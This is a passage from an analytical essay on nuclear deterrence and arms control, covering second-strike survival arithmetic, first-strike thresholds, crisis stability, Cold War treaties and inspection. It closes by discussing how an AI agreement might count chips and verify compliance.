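5. They have to get past the enemy's fighters and missile defences.
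6. They have to destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation.

A force that fails at any one of these does not deter, and in 1958 the American force had trouble with several. Congressional hearings in 1956 had put the bombers' flying time at about 4 per cent of the month, including flights without bombs, though many people believed that a third of them were always in the air. A Soviet missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy a squadron that, with its tanker aircraft, might cost half a billion dollars over five years. Even after allowing for inaccurate and unreliable missiles, the cost ratio favoured the attacker by about ten to one, so a defender could not make itself safe by building more bases.

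Wohlstetter was less convincing about uncertainty. He argued that Western ignorance about Soviet missiles would not deter the Soviet Union, because the attacker could study the defences and choose the best moment. The attacker did have these advantages, but it could never rehearse the attack, and had to trust that thousands of complicated machines would work together the first time. If Brodie was right that a good chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, the attacker's own doubts matter a great deal. They would not have saved Rovere's ten bombers, but they would help protect a large force spread among submarines, aircraft and underground silos.

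### How much destruction is enough

Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defence from 1961 to 1968, tried to quantify the requirement, which he called assured destruction. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* defined it as the clear ability to destroy Soviet or Chinese society even after a surprise attack. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011), his first standard required retaliation to kill 25 to 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy two-thirds of Soviet industry. He later lowered this to 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry.

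Two of his former officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, published the calculations behind these figures in 1971. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on their book reports that analysts estimated 100 delivered one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, 15 per cent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 per cent of Soviet industry. A second hundred would raise those shares only to 21 and 72 per cent. Beyond that, each additional warhead added less damage for its cost, and the standard lay roughly where the gains were levelling off.

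The figures also helped McNamara resist the Air Force, which wanted 2,400 to 10,000 of the new Minuteman missiles. His adviser William Kaufmann recalled, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, that McNamara kept asking him, "What's the ceiling on this thing?" McGeorge Bundy, then the national security adviser, said McNamara settled on 1,000 because Congress would accept that number as large enough.

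None of this measured what Soviet leaders feared. Wohlstetter had warned that "extinction" was too vague a word, since the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well. A standard of killing 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population meant roughly 50 to 60 million deaths, probably within days. McNamara was guarding against a Soviet leader who might accept losses on the scale of the Second World War again. If Brodie was right, a far smaller force would have deterred most leaders.

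McNamara's method made planners count the weapons that would survive an attack. In his memorandum to Johnson, Minuteman II missiles cost $4.5 million per thousand pounds of payload in the inventory, while submarine-launched Polaris missiles cost $14.2 million. After a heavy Soviet attack, the cost per thousand pounds of reliable, surviving payload rose to $62 million for Minuteman and $31.8 million for Polaris. Polaris became the cheaper of the two because its submarines were hard to find.

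### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose a country has N launchers and an attack destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. On average N(1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survive is p^N. With 300 launchers and p = 0.95, about 15 survive on average. The chance that none survive is about 2 in 10 million, and the chance that fewer than five survive is about 7 in 10,000. To have an even chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would need p to be about 0.998. If the country had only ten launchers, p = 0.95 would give the attacker a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all.

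Fifteen surviving launchers are well short of what McNamara required, and they still have to clear the last four of Wohlstetter's hurdles. If four-fifths get past each hurdle and each launcher carries one warhead, about six warheads destroy their targets. Six ruined cities would be the worst single-day disaster in Russian or American history, and most leaders would not risk it for anything they could hope to gain. The number of warheads needed for deterrence depends on who is deterring whom, so this kind of calculation cannot settle it.

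The result also depends on the assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the attacker can cut every launcher off from its orders, for example by destroying the command centres and jamming the radio links. The average number of usable launchers falls only from 15 to about 14, so a planner who looks at averages will hardly notice. But the chance of no retaliation rises about 240,000-fold, from 2 in 10 million to slightly more than 1 in 20. Building another 300 launchers would not bring it below 1 in 20, because they would depend on the same network.

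Brodie and Wohlstetter, pioneers of deterrence theory, both saw that retaliation could fail if the chain of command broke down. Brodie warned in 1946 that the United States had put its whole executive branch, the president's successors and its top commanders in one city, so one bomb might throw any resistance into confusion. Wohlstetter noted that submarines and airborne bombers, the weapons most likely to survive, had the most trouble receiving orders. Launchers can also share other weaknesses, such as a design flaw or a code that the enemy has broken. The United States kept bombers, land-based missiles and submarines because no single method of attack was likely to destroy all three. This reduced the danger of a shared weakness, but all three forces still depended on someone to give the order.

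### The prize that would justify a first strike

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), which is mainly about a race to build AGI, uses the nuclear standoff as a contrast and gives a formula for how much a state would have to gain before a first strike made sense. In the formula, q is the chance that the strike disarms the rival (Tan writes it as π), V is the value of the prize, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is a cost the attacker pays whether or not the strike succeeds. Tan defines I as the sunk cost of investment in the AGI race and does not redefine it for the nuclear case, where it most naturally means the cost of preparing and launching the attack.

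The expected payoff from striking is then qV − (1 − q)D − I. A state that waits keeps what it has, and Tan sets the value of waiting at about zero. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − q)D) / q.

With I = 1, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Chance that the strike succeeds (q) | V* if retaliation costs 100 | V* if retaliation costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 | 3 |
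| 0.9 | 12 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 202 |
| 0.05 | 1,920 | 3,820 |

When a first strike is almost sure to work (q = 0.99), a state would attack for a prize worth one-fiftieth of the damage it was risking. At q = 0.5, the prize would have to be worth slightly more than the destruction of the attacker's own society, and it is hard to think of a province or an alliance worth that much. When the strike is almost sure to work, doubling the destructiveness of retaliation barely changes this threshold, but making the retaliatory force harder to destroy raises it enormously, which supports Wohlstetter's emphasis on the survival of the force over the number of bombs.

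With 300 independent launchers and p = 0.95, the survival arithmetic gives a q of about 2 in 10 million, so V* is close to half a billion. Adding the 5 per cent chance of cutting off the command network lowers V* to about 1,900, but the prize would still have to be worth nineteen times the damage to justify an attack. On these assumptions, a calm leader has no reason to attack unless the force is very vulnerable, so the balance is sturdier than the title of Wohlstetter's paper implies.

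The formula leaves out several important things. It treats a strike that destroys 295 of 300 launchers as the same failure as one that destroys none, although the first would leave the attacker facing much lighter retaliation and perhaps still able to win. It also assumes that players are risk-neutral, so that a 1 per cent chance of losing everything counts the same as the certain loss of 1 per cent of it. And it leaves V to the attacker's judgement. A government that wants a border province will never reach the threshold, but one that believes the whole future of humanity depends on its creed might put V above any damage that weapons can do, in which case no improvement in submarines would deter it.

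### When both sides expect war

Tan assumes that waiting is safe, which is reasonable in ordinary times but not in a crisis, when a leader who waits may be attacked. Wohlstetter called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks". He thought Soviet leaders who faced defeat in a smaller war, revolts among their satellites or an expected American attack might see a surprise strike as the less dangerous choice.

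Adding one term to the formula shows this. Let s be the chance that the rival will strike first if the leader waits, and suppose that suffering a first strike brings a loss of 100, the same as retaliation. Waiting then has an expected loss of 100s, while striking first for no prize has an expected loss of 1 + 100(1 − q). At q = 0.9 the expected loss from striking is 11, so striking is better once s exceeds 11 per cent. At q = 0.5 the threshold is 51 per cent. When q is close to zero, the expected loss from striking is about 101, so waiting is better even if the rival is certain to attack.

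Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it expects war. Without it, each side's fear of attack increases the other's. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. McNamara told Johnson that a surprise attack was especially unlikely in normal times, and listed fear of an American pre-emptive strike among the reasons the Soviet Union might start a nuclear war. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Schelling (1960) complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might begin.

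The leaders' beliefs about q matter here as much as its true value. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller extends the point to AI. He argues that fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm its opponents could provoke an attack, even if the fear were unfounded.

Under mutual vulnerability, each side is safer if the other's missiles are hard to destroy, because a rival whose missiles would survive an attack has no reason to fire early. Counterforce weapons, which target an opponent's weapons and command systems, make the rival more nervous even if their owner never intends to use them first. Missile defenses around one's own cities can have the same effect, since they would work best against the few missiles that survived a first strike. McNamara noticed that the Soviet government seemed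 to view American forces as a possible first-strike threat and was putting its new missiles in hardened, dispersed silos. He advised Johnson to take the Soviet interest in a protected force into account.

The worst combination in a weapon is power and exposure to attack. In 1958 the United States was preparing to base Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, close to the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter pointed out that they needed liquid oxygen, which crews could not keep in them for long, and that the Soviets could launch a huge attack on them with little warning. Such missiles might be useful for a first strike, but nobody could count on them for retaliation.

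### The ceiling on coercion and the violence below it

A bloc that wants to replace its rival's political system can invade and occupy the country, or it can threaten so much harm that the rival gives in. An invasion gives the defenders their strongest possible reason to use nuclear weapons, since they are about to lose their country anyway. If the rival can destroy the bloc in return, a threat of destruction works only if the rival believes the bloc would rather perish than drop its demand.

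Both sides can usually tell how much is at stake. People value their own institutions more than foreigners value changing them, and the difference grows as a demand comes closer to surrender. The Soviet Union could plausibly run some risk of war over West Berlin, but not accept ruin to impose communism on the United States. The threat of retaliation therefore limits what one nuclear power can demand of another, even when it has superior conventional forces. In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even a state with a massive economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

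The threat of retaliation protects a nuclear power's home territory much better than it protects anyone else. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling contrasted Churchill's promise to fight on the beaches, which nobody thought was a calculated policy, with Britain's deliberate decision to declare war over Poland. He wrote that some threats are believable by nature, some become believable only if governments work at it, and some will always look like bluffs. The United States had to work hard to convince others that it would keep its promise to use nuclear weapons on behalf of Western Europe. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York for Paris, and built a French nuclear force partly for that reason.

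Mutual vulnerability may increase violence below the nuclear level. The more confident each side is that the other will not start a nuclear war over a minor issue, the more safely it can arm rebels, overthrow the other's client governments or fight a limited war. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this in 1965, and it became known as the stability-instability paradox.

The Korean War, though fought before both sides had secure retaliatory forces, showed what such limits might look like. Schelling's list of them included no nuclear weapons, no attacks on Chinese territory and no bombing of ships at sea. It also included "no Russians", though it later emerged that Soviet pilots had secretly flown there and that Washington had kept quiet about it. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir near Kargil. India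 drove them back without sending its army across the line. Pakistan's nuclear weapons may have encouraged the intrusion, but the two countries' arsenals also gave both governments reasons to contain it.

The paradox is weaker if small wars can grow into large ones that nobody intended, because governments that know this will be cautious about small wars too. But that caution depends on some risk of catastrophe, so a nuclear balance probably cannot both be completely safe and discourage minor aggression. Between rival creeds, assured retaliation therefore protects the survival of the nuclear powers but does much less for people in the countries they compete over.

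### Why retaliate once everything is lost?

Suppose deterrence fails and an attack destroys most of the victim's cities. The surviving leaders can kill tens of millions of foreigners, most of whom had no say in the attack. Retaliating will save nobody and may provoke further strikes on the survivors. If the leaders are rational and decent, they have strong reasons to hold back, and an attacker who knows this can ignore the threat.

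In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka described situations in which intending to retaliate would very probably prevent a terrible wrong, but actually retaliating, if deterrence failed, would be both harmful and wrong. In such a case it may be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. But fully rational and good people cannot sincerely intend to retaliate if they know they would have conclusive reasons not to. They may therefore have a moral reason to corrupt themselves by becoming people who would take revenge.

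Kavka later illustrated the difficulty with a simpler case. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You will be paid before the time comes to drink it, and you keep the money even if you don't. But if you know that tomorrow you will have no reason to drink it, you will struggle to intend it tonight. A state trying to deter a nuclear attack is in a similar position, with far more at stake.

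The philosopher David Gauthier rejected the gap between intention and action, arguing that if adopting a policy of retaliation is rational because of its expected benefits, carrying it out is rational too. His argument makes the threat believable, but it requires leaders to kill millions for a plan that has already failed. Most people will find Kavka's description closer to the choice leaders would face.

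A government might also bluff, privately intending never to retaliate. But it would still have to train thousands of officers to obey a launch order, and they might follow that training whatever the leader had secretly decided. Under Brodie's low standard, an attacker can be deterred without being sure that the victim will retaliate. Grief, anger, habit and standing orders could all lead people to retaliate even when a philosopher would advise against it, so no sensible attacker would risk its own country on the assumption that they would hold back.

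For smaller stakes, Schelling proposed what he called the threat that leaves something to chance. A president could not plausibly promise to start a nuclear war over West Berlin, but he could put troops and ships where fighting might break out and spread in ways neither government controlled. Suppose that nuclear war would be a loss of 100 for each side, that the Soviet Union values West Berlin at 5, and that the crisis carries a 6 per cent chance of war. Challenging the Americans then brings an expected loss of 6 for a gain of 5, although nobody has decided to start a war. The United States runs the same risk, so standing firm is worthwhile only if it values West Berlin at more than 6. The side that cares more can usually tolerate more risk, but so can a side that is merely more reckless.

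Governments have also let people other than the national leader decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s Eisenhower authorised certain American commanders to use them if an attack made it impossible to reach him. A new British prime minister writes letters to the captains of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Nobody else knows what the letters contain. Delegating authority makes it harder for an attacker to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war by mistake. Wohlstetter had already warned that dispersing control over weapons makes accidents more likely, and that a missile, unlike a bomber, cannot return to base after a false alarm.

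If a machine controlled retaliation, the threat would not depend on anyone's motive for carrying it out. In 1960 the RAND strategist Herman Kahn imagined a Doomsday Machine, a computer connected to enough bombs to destroy all human life, which would set them off automatically if the enemy did something forbidden. The threat would be believable, but Kahn emphasised that it was completely unacceptable because any error would kill everyone. Schelling described the same tension in milder systems as a choice between making retaliation as automatic as possible and keeping deliberate control over it.

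In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union put into service a partly automatic system called Perimeter. According to later accounts by people who worked on it, leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the high command, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a protected bunker. The crew could send up command rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers had considered a fully automatic version but kept people in the last step.

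The Soviet government did not announce Perimeter, so the system could do little to deter American leaders who had never heard of it. According to some of its designers, a Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning of attack could turn the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. On their account, Perimeter served crisis stability more than deterrence, because it gave the leader a reason not to launch in response to a radar signal that might be false.

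## Arms control and the pace of technological change

Each superpower took years to build a secure second-strike force, and new weapons soon began to threaten it again. Comparisons between nuclear weapons and AI tend to omit this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats a contrast that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew in 2023 between nuclear weapons, which evolved over decades, and AI, which moves so fast that a limit may be out of date before negotiators finish discussing it. If so, the Cold War peace depended partly on slow technological change, and the fifth premise of the argument from precedent, that the same conditions would recur, fails. The history of nuclear weapons supports only part of this reasoning.

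### Fifteen years of shocks, then a plateau

American intelligence analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in about 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In 1952 the United States exploded a thermonuclear device, which draws much of its energy from fusing hydrogen. Its yield was about 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a weaker thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a design comparable to the American one in 1955. In August 1957 a Soviet rocket flew an intercontinental distance, which cut a warhead's journey between the two countries from about ten hours by bomber to about half an hour. The first American submarine with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960. By then the American stockpile had grown from about 170 warheads in 1949 to more than 18,000.

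| Years | New technology | Crises and wars nearby | Agreements nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Soviet atomic bomb | Berlin blockade, Korean War | None |
| 1952–55 | Thermonuclear weapons | Taiwan Strait (1954–55) | None |
| 1957–59 | Intercontinental missiles | Berlin (1958–61) | Informal pause in nuclear tests (1958–61) |
| 1960 | Missile submarines | Cuba (1962) | Hotline and partial test ban (1963) |
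| 1970–75 | Multiple warheads on one missile | American nuclear alert during the Middle East war (1973) | ABM Treaty and SALT I (1972) |
| Late 1970s and 1980s | High accuracy | Afghanistan (1979), war scare over a NATO exercise (1983) | SALT II (1979), INF Treaty (1987), START I (1991) |

Some of the worst confrontations grew out of the new weapons. Khrushchev boasted about his missiles after the launch of Sputnik, and in November 1958 he demanded that Western troops leave Berlin within six months. American reconnaissance satellites showed in 1961 that he had hardly any intercontinental missiles. The next year he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for the shortage.

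The United States stopped adding launchers after 1967, when it had 1,054 missiles on land and 656 on submarines. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more missiles on land and had modern missile submarines on patrol, and the first treaties limiting these forces followed in 1972. This sequence suggests that stability came when rapid change levelled off and each side knew that both could retaliate. But relations might have calmed anyway. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and the Berlin Wall had stopped the flight of East Germans that made Berlin so contentious. The United States had also refrained from attacking in the 1950s, when Soviet retaliatory forces were far from secure.

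The plateau was in the number of launchers, and engineers went on improving what the launchers carried. They measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable, C, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance R, its chance of doing so is

p = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²).

The radius within which a warhead can destroy a missile silo grows only with the cube root of its explosive yield, so halving the median miss distance helps an attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. The first American intercontinental missiles had a median miss distance of two or three kilometres, and the MX missile of 1986 had one of about 100 metres. If the lethal radius is 300 metres, a warhead's chance of destroying a silo is about 1 per cent with a median miss distance of 2,500 metres, 22 per cent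 at 500 metres and 99.8 per cent at 100 metres. An attacker needs roughly a 99.8 per cent chance against each silo to have an even chance of destroying all of 300 silos, if the outcomes are independent. Missiles also fail on the pad or in flight, so nobody could count on 99.8 per cent, but by the 1980s a silo offered much less protection than it once had.

The nuclear balance probably survived improvements in missile accuracy because part of each side's retaliatory force, such as submarines that the other side could not find, stayed out of reach. Rapid technological change is most dangerous when it exposes such forces faster than their owners can hide or replace them, and AI may leave less time to do either.

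### What the treaties counted

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited defences against ballistic missiles. Each country could defend two sites with 100 interceptors at each, reduced to one site in 1974, and neither could develop defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. A hundred interceptors could not protect a country against thousands of warheads, so both populations stayed exposed to retaliation. Neither side needed extra missiles to get through the other's defences, and neither could hope to strike first and then shoot down the few missiles the other had left.

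The two governments signed a companion agreement at the same Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that froze the number of offensive launchers for five years.

| Agreement | Main limits | How each side checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Two sites of 100 interceptors each, later one | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | United States: 1,054 launchers on land, up to 710 on submarines. Soviet Union: about 1,618 and up to 950 | Satellites | Expired in 1977, though both sides kept to it |
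| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250; at most 1,320 with multiple warheads or long-range cruise missiles | Satellites and rules for counting each type | Never ratified; the United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors on site | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
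| START I (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | Inspectors, exchanges of data | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads | Up to 18 inspections a year, exchanges of data | Expired in February 2026 |

Negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see them. A silo took months to dig and a submarine took years to build, while a spare missile could be hidden in a large shed. Both sides agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them, and they set up a commission to discuss suspicious activity.

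In 1968 the United States began testing the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. Satellites could not see inside a missile's nose cone to count the warheads. The first missiles with MIRVs entered service in 1970, during the SALT negotiations. Each government proposed a ban that the other was almost sure to refuse. The American version required inspection on Soviet soil, and the Soviet version prohibited production and deployment but allowed the tests that Soviet engineers needed to catch up. The 1972 freeze on launchers therefore did not limit MIRVs. American officials had justified MIRVs as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but kept deploying them after the ABM Treaty restricted those defences. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs.

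Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys 800 silos on average and has no missiles left, while the victim has 200. If each missile carries ten, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo by firing only 200 missiles. Each silo then has a 4 per cent chance of surviving, so the attacker keeps 800 missiles and the victim about 40. The extra warheads give the attacker this advantage even though both sides have exactly the number of launchers the treaty allowed. The victim's 40 missiles could still deliver 400 warheads, so the attacker would still risk ruin.

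The Soviet Union flight-tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and put as many as ten on its largest missile. American critics of SALT, including Nitze, warned of a window of vulnerability, a period when a Soviet strike could destroy the thousand Minuteman missiles that the United States held for retaliation, because countermeasures were not yet in place. A presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft concluded in 1983 that submarines and bombers made the danger less urgent, and recommended a small missile with a single warhead. By September 1990 each superpower had more than 10,000 strategic warheads under the START counting rules, several times its total when the SALT talks began.

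Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, of which 1,846 were Soviet, and each had stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The prohibited SS-20 missile, which had three warheads, could pass for the permitted SS-25, which had one. Fujimoto and Benz describe the detector that inspectors used to tell the two apart by the neutrons they emitted. Under New START, inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads while covers hid the warheads' design.

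### Shared interest or competition by other means

Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961, before either superpower had accepted a limit on its missiles. They defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. Such cooperation could be tacit. It did not have to reduce the number of weapons, because a small exposed force is more tempting to attack than a large protected one.

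On this view, two governments that want each other's system to disappear still share an interest in avoiding accidental war. The best evidence is the ABM Treaty, in which both agreed to limit defences that might have protected their own people from missiles. Soviet leaders needed persuading before they signed it in 1972. When McNamara argued for such limits at a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, answered that defence was moral and aggression immoral.

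The historian John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that Nixon and Kissinger negotiated to improve the American position in a rivalry they expected to continue. The Vietnam War had turned much of Congress against military spending, and the missile defence programme had survived a tied Senate vote in 1969. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was building launchers quickly. Nixon gave up a defence that Congress might have cancelled anyway, and in return the Soviet Union stopped adding launchers. The deal did not limit multiple warheads, accuracy or cruise missiles, areas in which American engineers were ahead. Nixon's administration then asked for a new missile submarine and a new bomber. The Soviet Union also used the freedom the deal left it, fitting much heavier missiles into modified silos.

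Maurer's account explains the omissions in SALT better than a shared interest in stability does. It explains the ABM Treaty less fully, because later presidents with friendlier Congresses stayed in the treaty for thirty years. The two motives can also coexist, since a state can agree to limit a competition and still seek an advantage in it.

If governments sign only treaties that suit their current position, however, those treaties may not survive a change in it. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, when it was much stronger than Russia and wanted a defence against smaller states. The next day Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that had never taken effect and would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles. People who credit arms control with the long peace therefore have to explain why each side kept to its agreements. Each did so partly because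 the other side's weapons meant it would gain nothing by breaking them, so arms control owed much of its effect to deterrence.

### The price of being inspected

If two rivals each build a hundred missiles instead of fifty, usually neither gains an advantage and both are poorer. Even so, agreements to build less are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to the difficulty of monitoring. Inspections must be thorough enough to reveal cheating, but inspections that thorough may also reveal where a country's forces are, how they work and how to destroy them.

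A government that cheats on a treaty gains G if undetected and loses L if caught, and its chance of being caught is d. Cheating is not worthwhile once d exceeds G/(G + L), so if G is 10 and L is 30, inspectors need more than a 25 per cent chance of catching a violation. If the treaty saves the inspected country 5, but inspections that thorough expose secrets worth 8 to its enemies, the country will refuse, even though it would have kept the treaty and both sides would have been better off.

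In many Cold War negotiations, the two sides disagreed about how much inspection to allow. Khrushchev dismissed Eisenhower's 1955 offer of mutual surveillance flights as a licence to spy. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union would allow two or three. The treaty they signed that summer covered only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground testing continued for decades. American officials also wanted to protect secrets. In the INF Treaty talks they had demanded inspections anywhere at short notice, but when Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections, they began to worry about Soviet visitors in their own factories and reduced their demands.

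In the 1990s Iraq had good reason to fear that UN weapons inspectors would help an enemy target it. American intelligence officers used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings in December 1998. Coe and Vaynman treat Iraq as a central case. A country that trusts its retaliatory force, which Iraq never had, can risk revealing more, because an enemy who knows the location of every silo still cannot find the submarines. This may be one reason why serious arms limits came only after 1970.

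### After New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the treaty's numerical limits. New START expired in February 2026. Soon afterwards, in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

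Putin had offered to keep to the central limits a little longer if the United States did the same. In its editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for arms control treaties, blames Trump for rejecting the offer. The Russian government says it never got a reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which cites a Russian state broadcaster.

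One obstacle to a new agreement is deciding whose weapons to count. The American government wants to include China, and Russia wants to take account of British and French weapons. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and reports that China still wants those two countries to make large cuts first. With three rivals instead of two, it is also impossible for each to match the others' combined total. If they have a, b and c warheads, then a must be at least b + c and b at least a + c, which is possible only if c is zero. All three can have a secure second strike without matching anyone, but their governments would have to accept being outnumbered.

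On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps towards limits, although a statement from Xi omitted the usual demand that the United States and Russia make cuts first. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, saw no grounds for expecting formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China included, according to *Рябков* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ.

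Some older, more modest arrangements have outlasted the limits. The United States and Russia still notify each other before certain missile launches, and each runs a nuclear risk reduction centre around the clock. On 11 September 2001, American officials used theirs to assure Moscow that the alert of American forces was not aimed at Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that China set up a similar centre and join a three-way agreement on launch notices. It also raises the more ambitious idea of a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country, which China is unlikely to reach even if it loads every launcher. Without inspections, though, nobody could be sure how many warheads each missile carried, which was also true in the 1970s.

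### What an agreement on AI could count

An AI treaty would need an equivalent of the missile silo, something essential to its owner that outsiders can see. The nearest candidates are advanced chips and data centres. Few factories can make the chips, and the largest data centres need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

A limit on AI chips would have the same weakness as a limit on missile launchers, because better software lets each chip do more, just as MIRVs let each missile hit more targets. If software doubled the useful work of a chip every year, a fixed stock of chips would do 32 times as much work after five years. Software advances would also be harder to detect, because a new training method leaves no trace outside the building, whereas other countries could watch MIRV tests with radar. Counting the chips in a country would miss the computing power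 its companies rent abroad.

AI capabilities are even harder to measure. As Fujimoto and Benz point out, nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. No equivalent instrument measures what an AI system could do, and researchers cannot yet determine this by studying a model's internal workings. Testers may miss an ability, and a developer can add one later with further training. Unlike bombs, model weights can be copied by anyone who obtains them.

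Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply her earlier reasoning to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military versions are often the same, and inspecting them would require access to both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. Firms would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from rich markets. This might help govern weapons that use AI, but it would do much less to govern a general-purpose system sold as a civilian product, because its owner could use it to plan cyberattacks while it was still labelled civilian.

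Technical safeguards could limit the secrets that inspection reveals, as the neutron detector and the warhead covers did. In *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would carry a small additional processor in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove what the chip had done or would do, and could enforce rules. A government might, for instance, prove without handing over the model that a training run had stayed below an agreed size.

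Rivals would first have to trust the additional processor. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, and suggest that countries design the system together and justify each choice. If they could not cooperate on a design, two blocs could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock whenever their outputs differed. Inspectors would also watch the factories, and an international body would keep a register of chips, chip factories and data centres. National intelligence agencies would look for anything hidden.

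If inspectors take apart one finished device in every thousand and someone has tampered with n devices, the chance of finding at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^n. That is 63 per cent for a thousand devices, about 10 per cent for a hundred and 0.1 per cent for one. The method works against a country secretly equipping a large data centre, but hardly works against the theft of a model, for which, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, one compromised device might be enough. Powerful chips made without the additional processor would also need controls, or a country could stockpile them.

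Even perfect detection would not settle what happens to a country that cheats. Aarne and Petrie assume that other countries could deter violations by threatening some form of retaliation. An AI treaty of this kind would therefore depend on a balance in which the threat is believable, as the nuclear treaties did.

### The US-China dialogue

The first official steps have been much smaller. American and Chinese officials held a single round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept export controls on chips out of the discussion.

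Days later, after Xi visited Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The sentence creating the channel does not define an incident or say when the channel will open.

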